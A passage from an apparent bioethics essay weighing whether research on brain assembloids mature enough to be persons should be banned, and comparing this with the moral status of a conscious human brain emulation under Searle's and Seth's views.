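The case for a ban would be strongest if the assembloid's brain were large and mature enough for it to be a person. Koplin and Savulescu note that some ethicists reject any invasive research on self-conscious beings, and even McKeown defends his position partly by arguing that organoids will differ greatly from human persons. A ban on assembling such a brain would probably meet little opposition, but the same reasoning would apply to a conscious emulation of a human. People who agreed to protect the assembloid would still disagree about the emulation, because on Searle's and Seth's views it would not be conscious.
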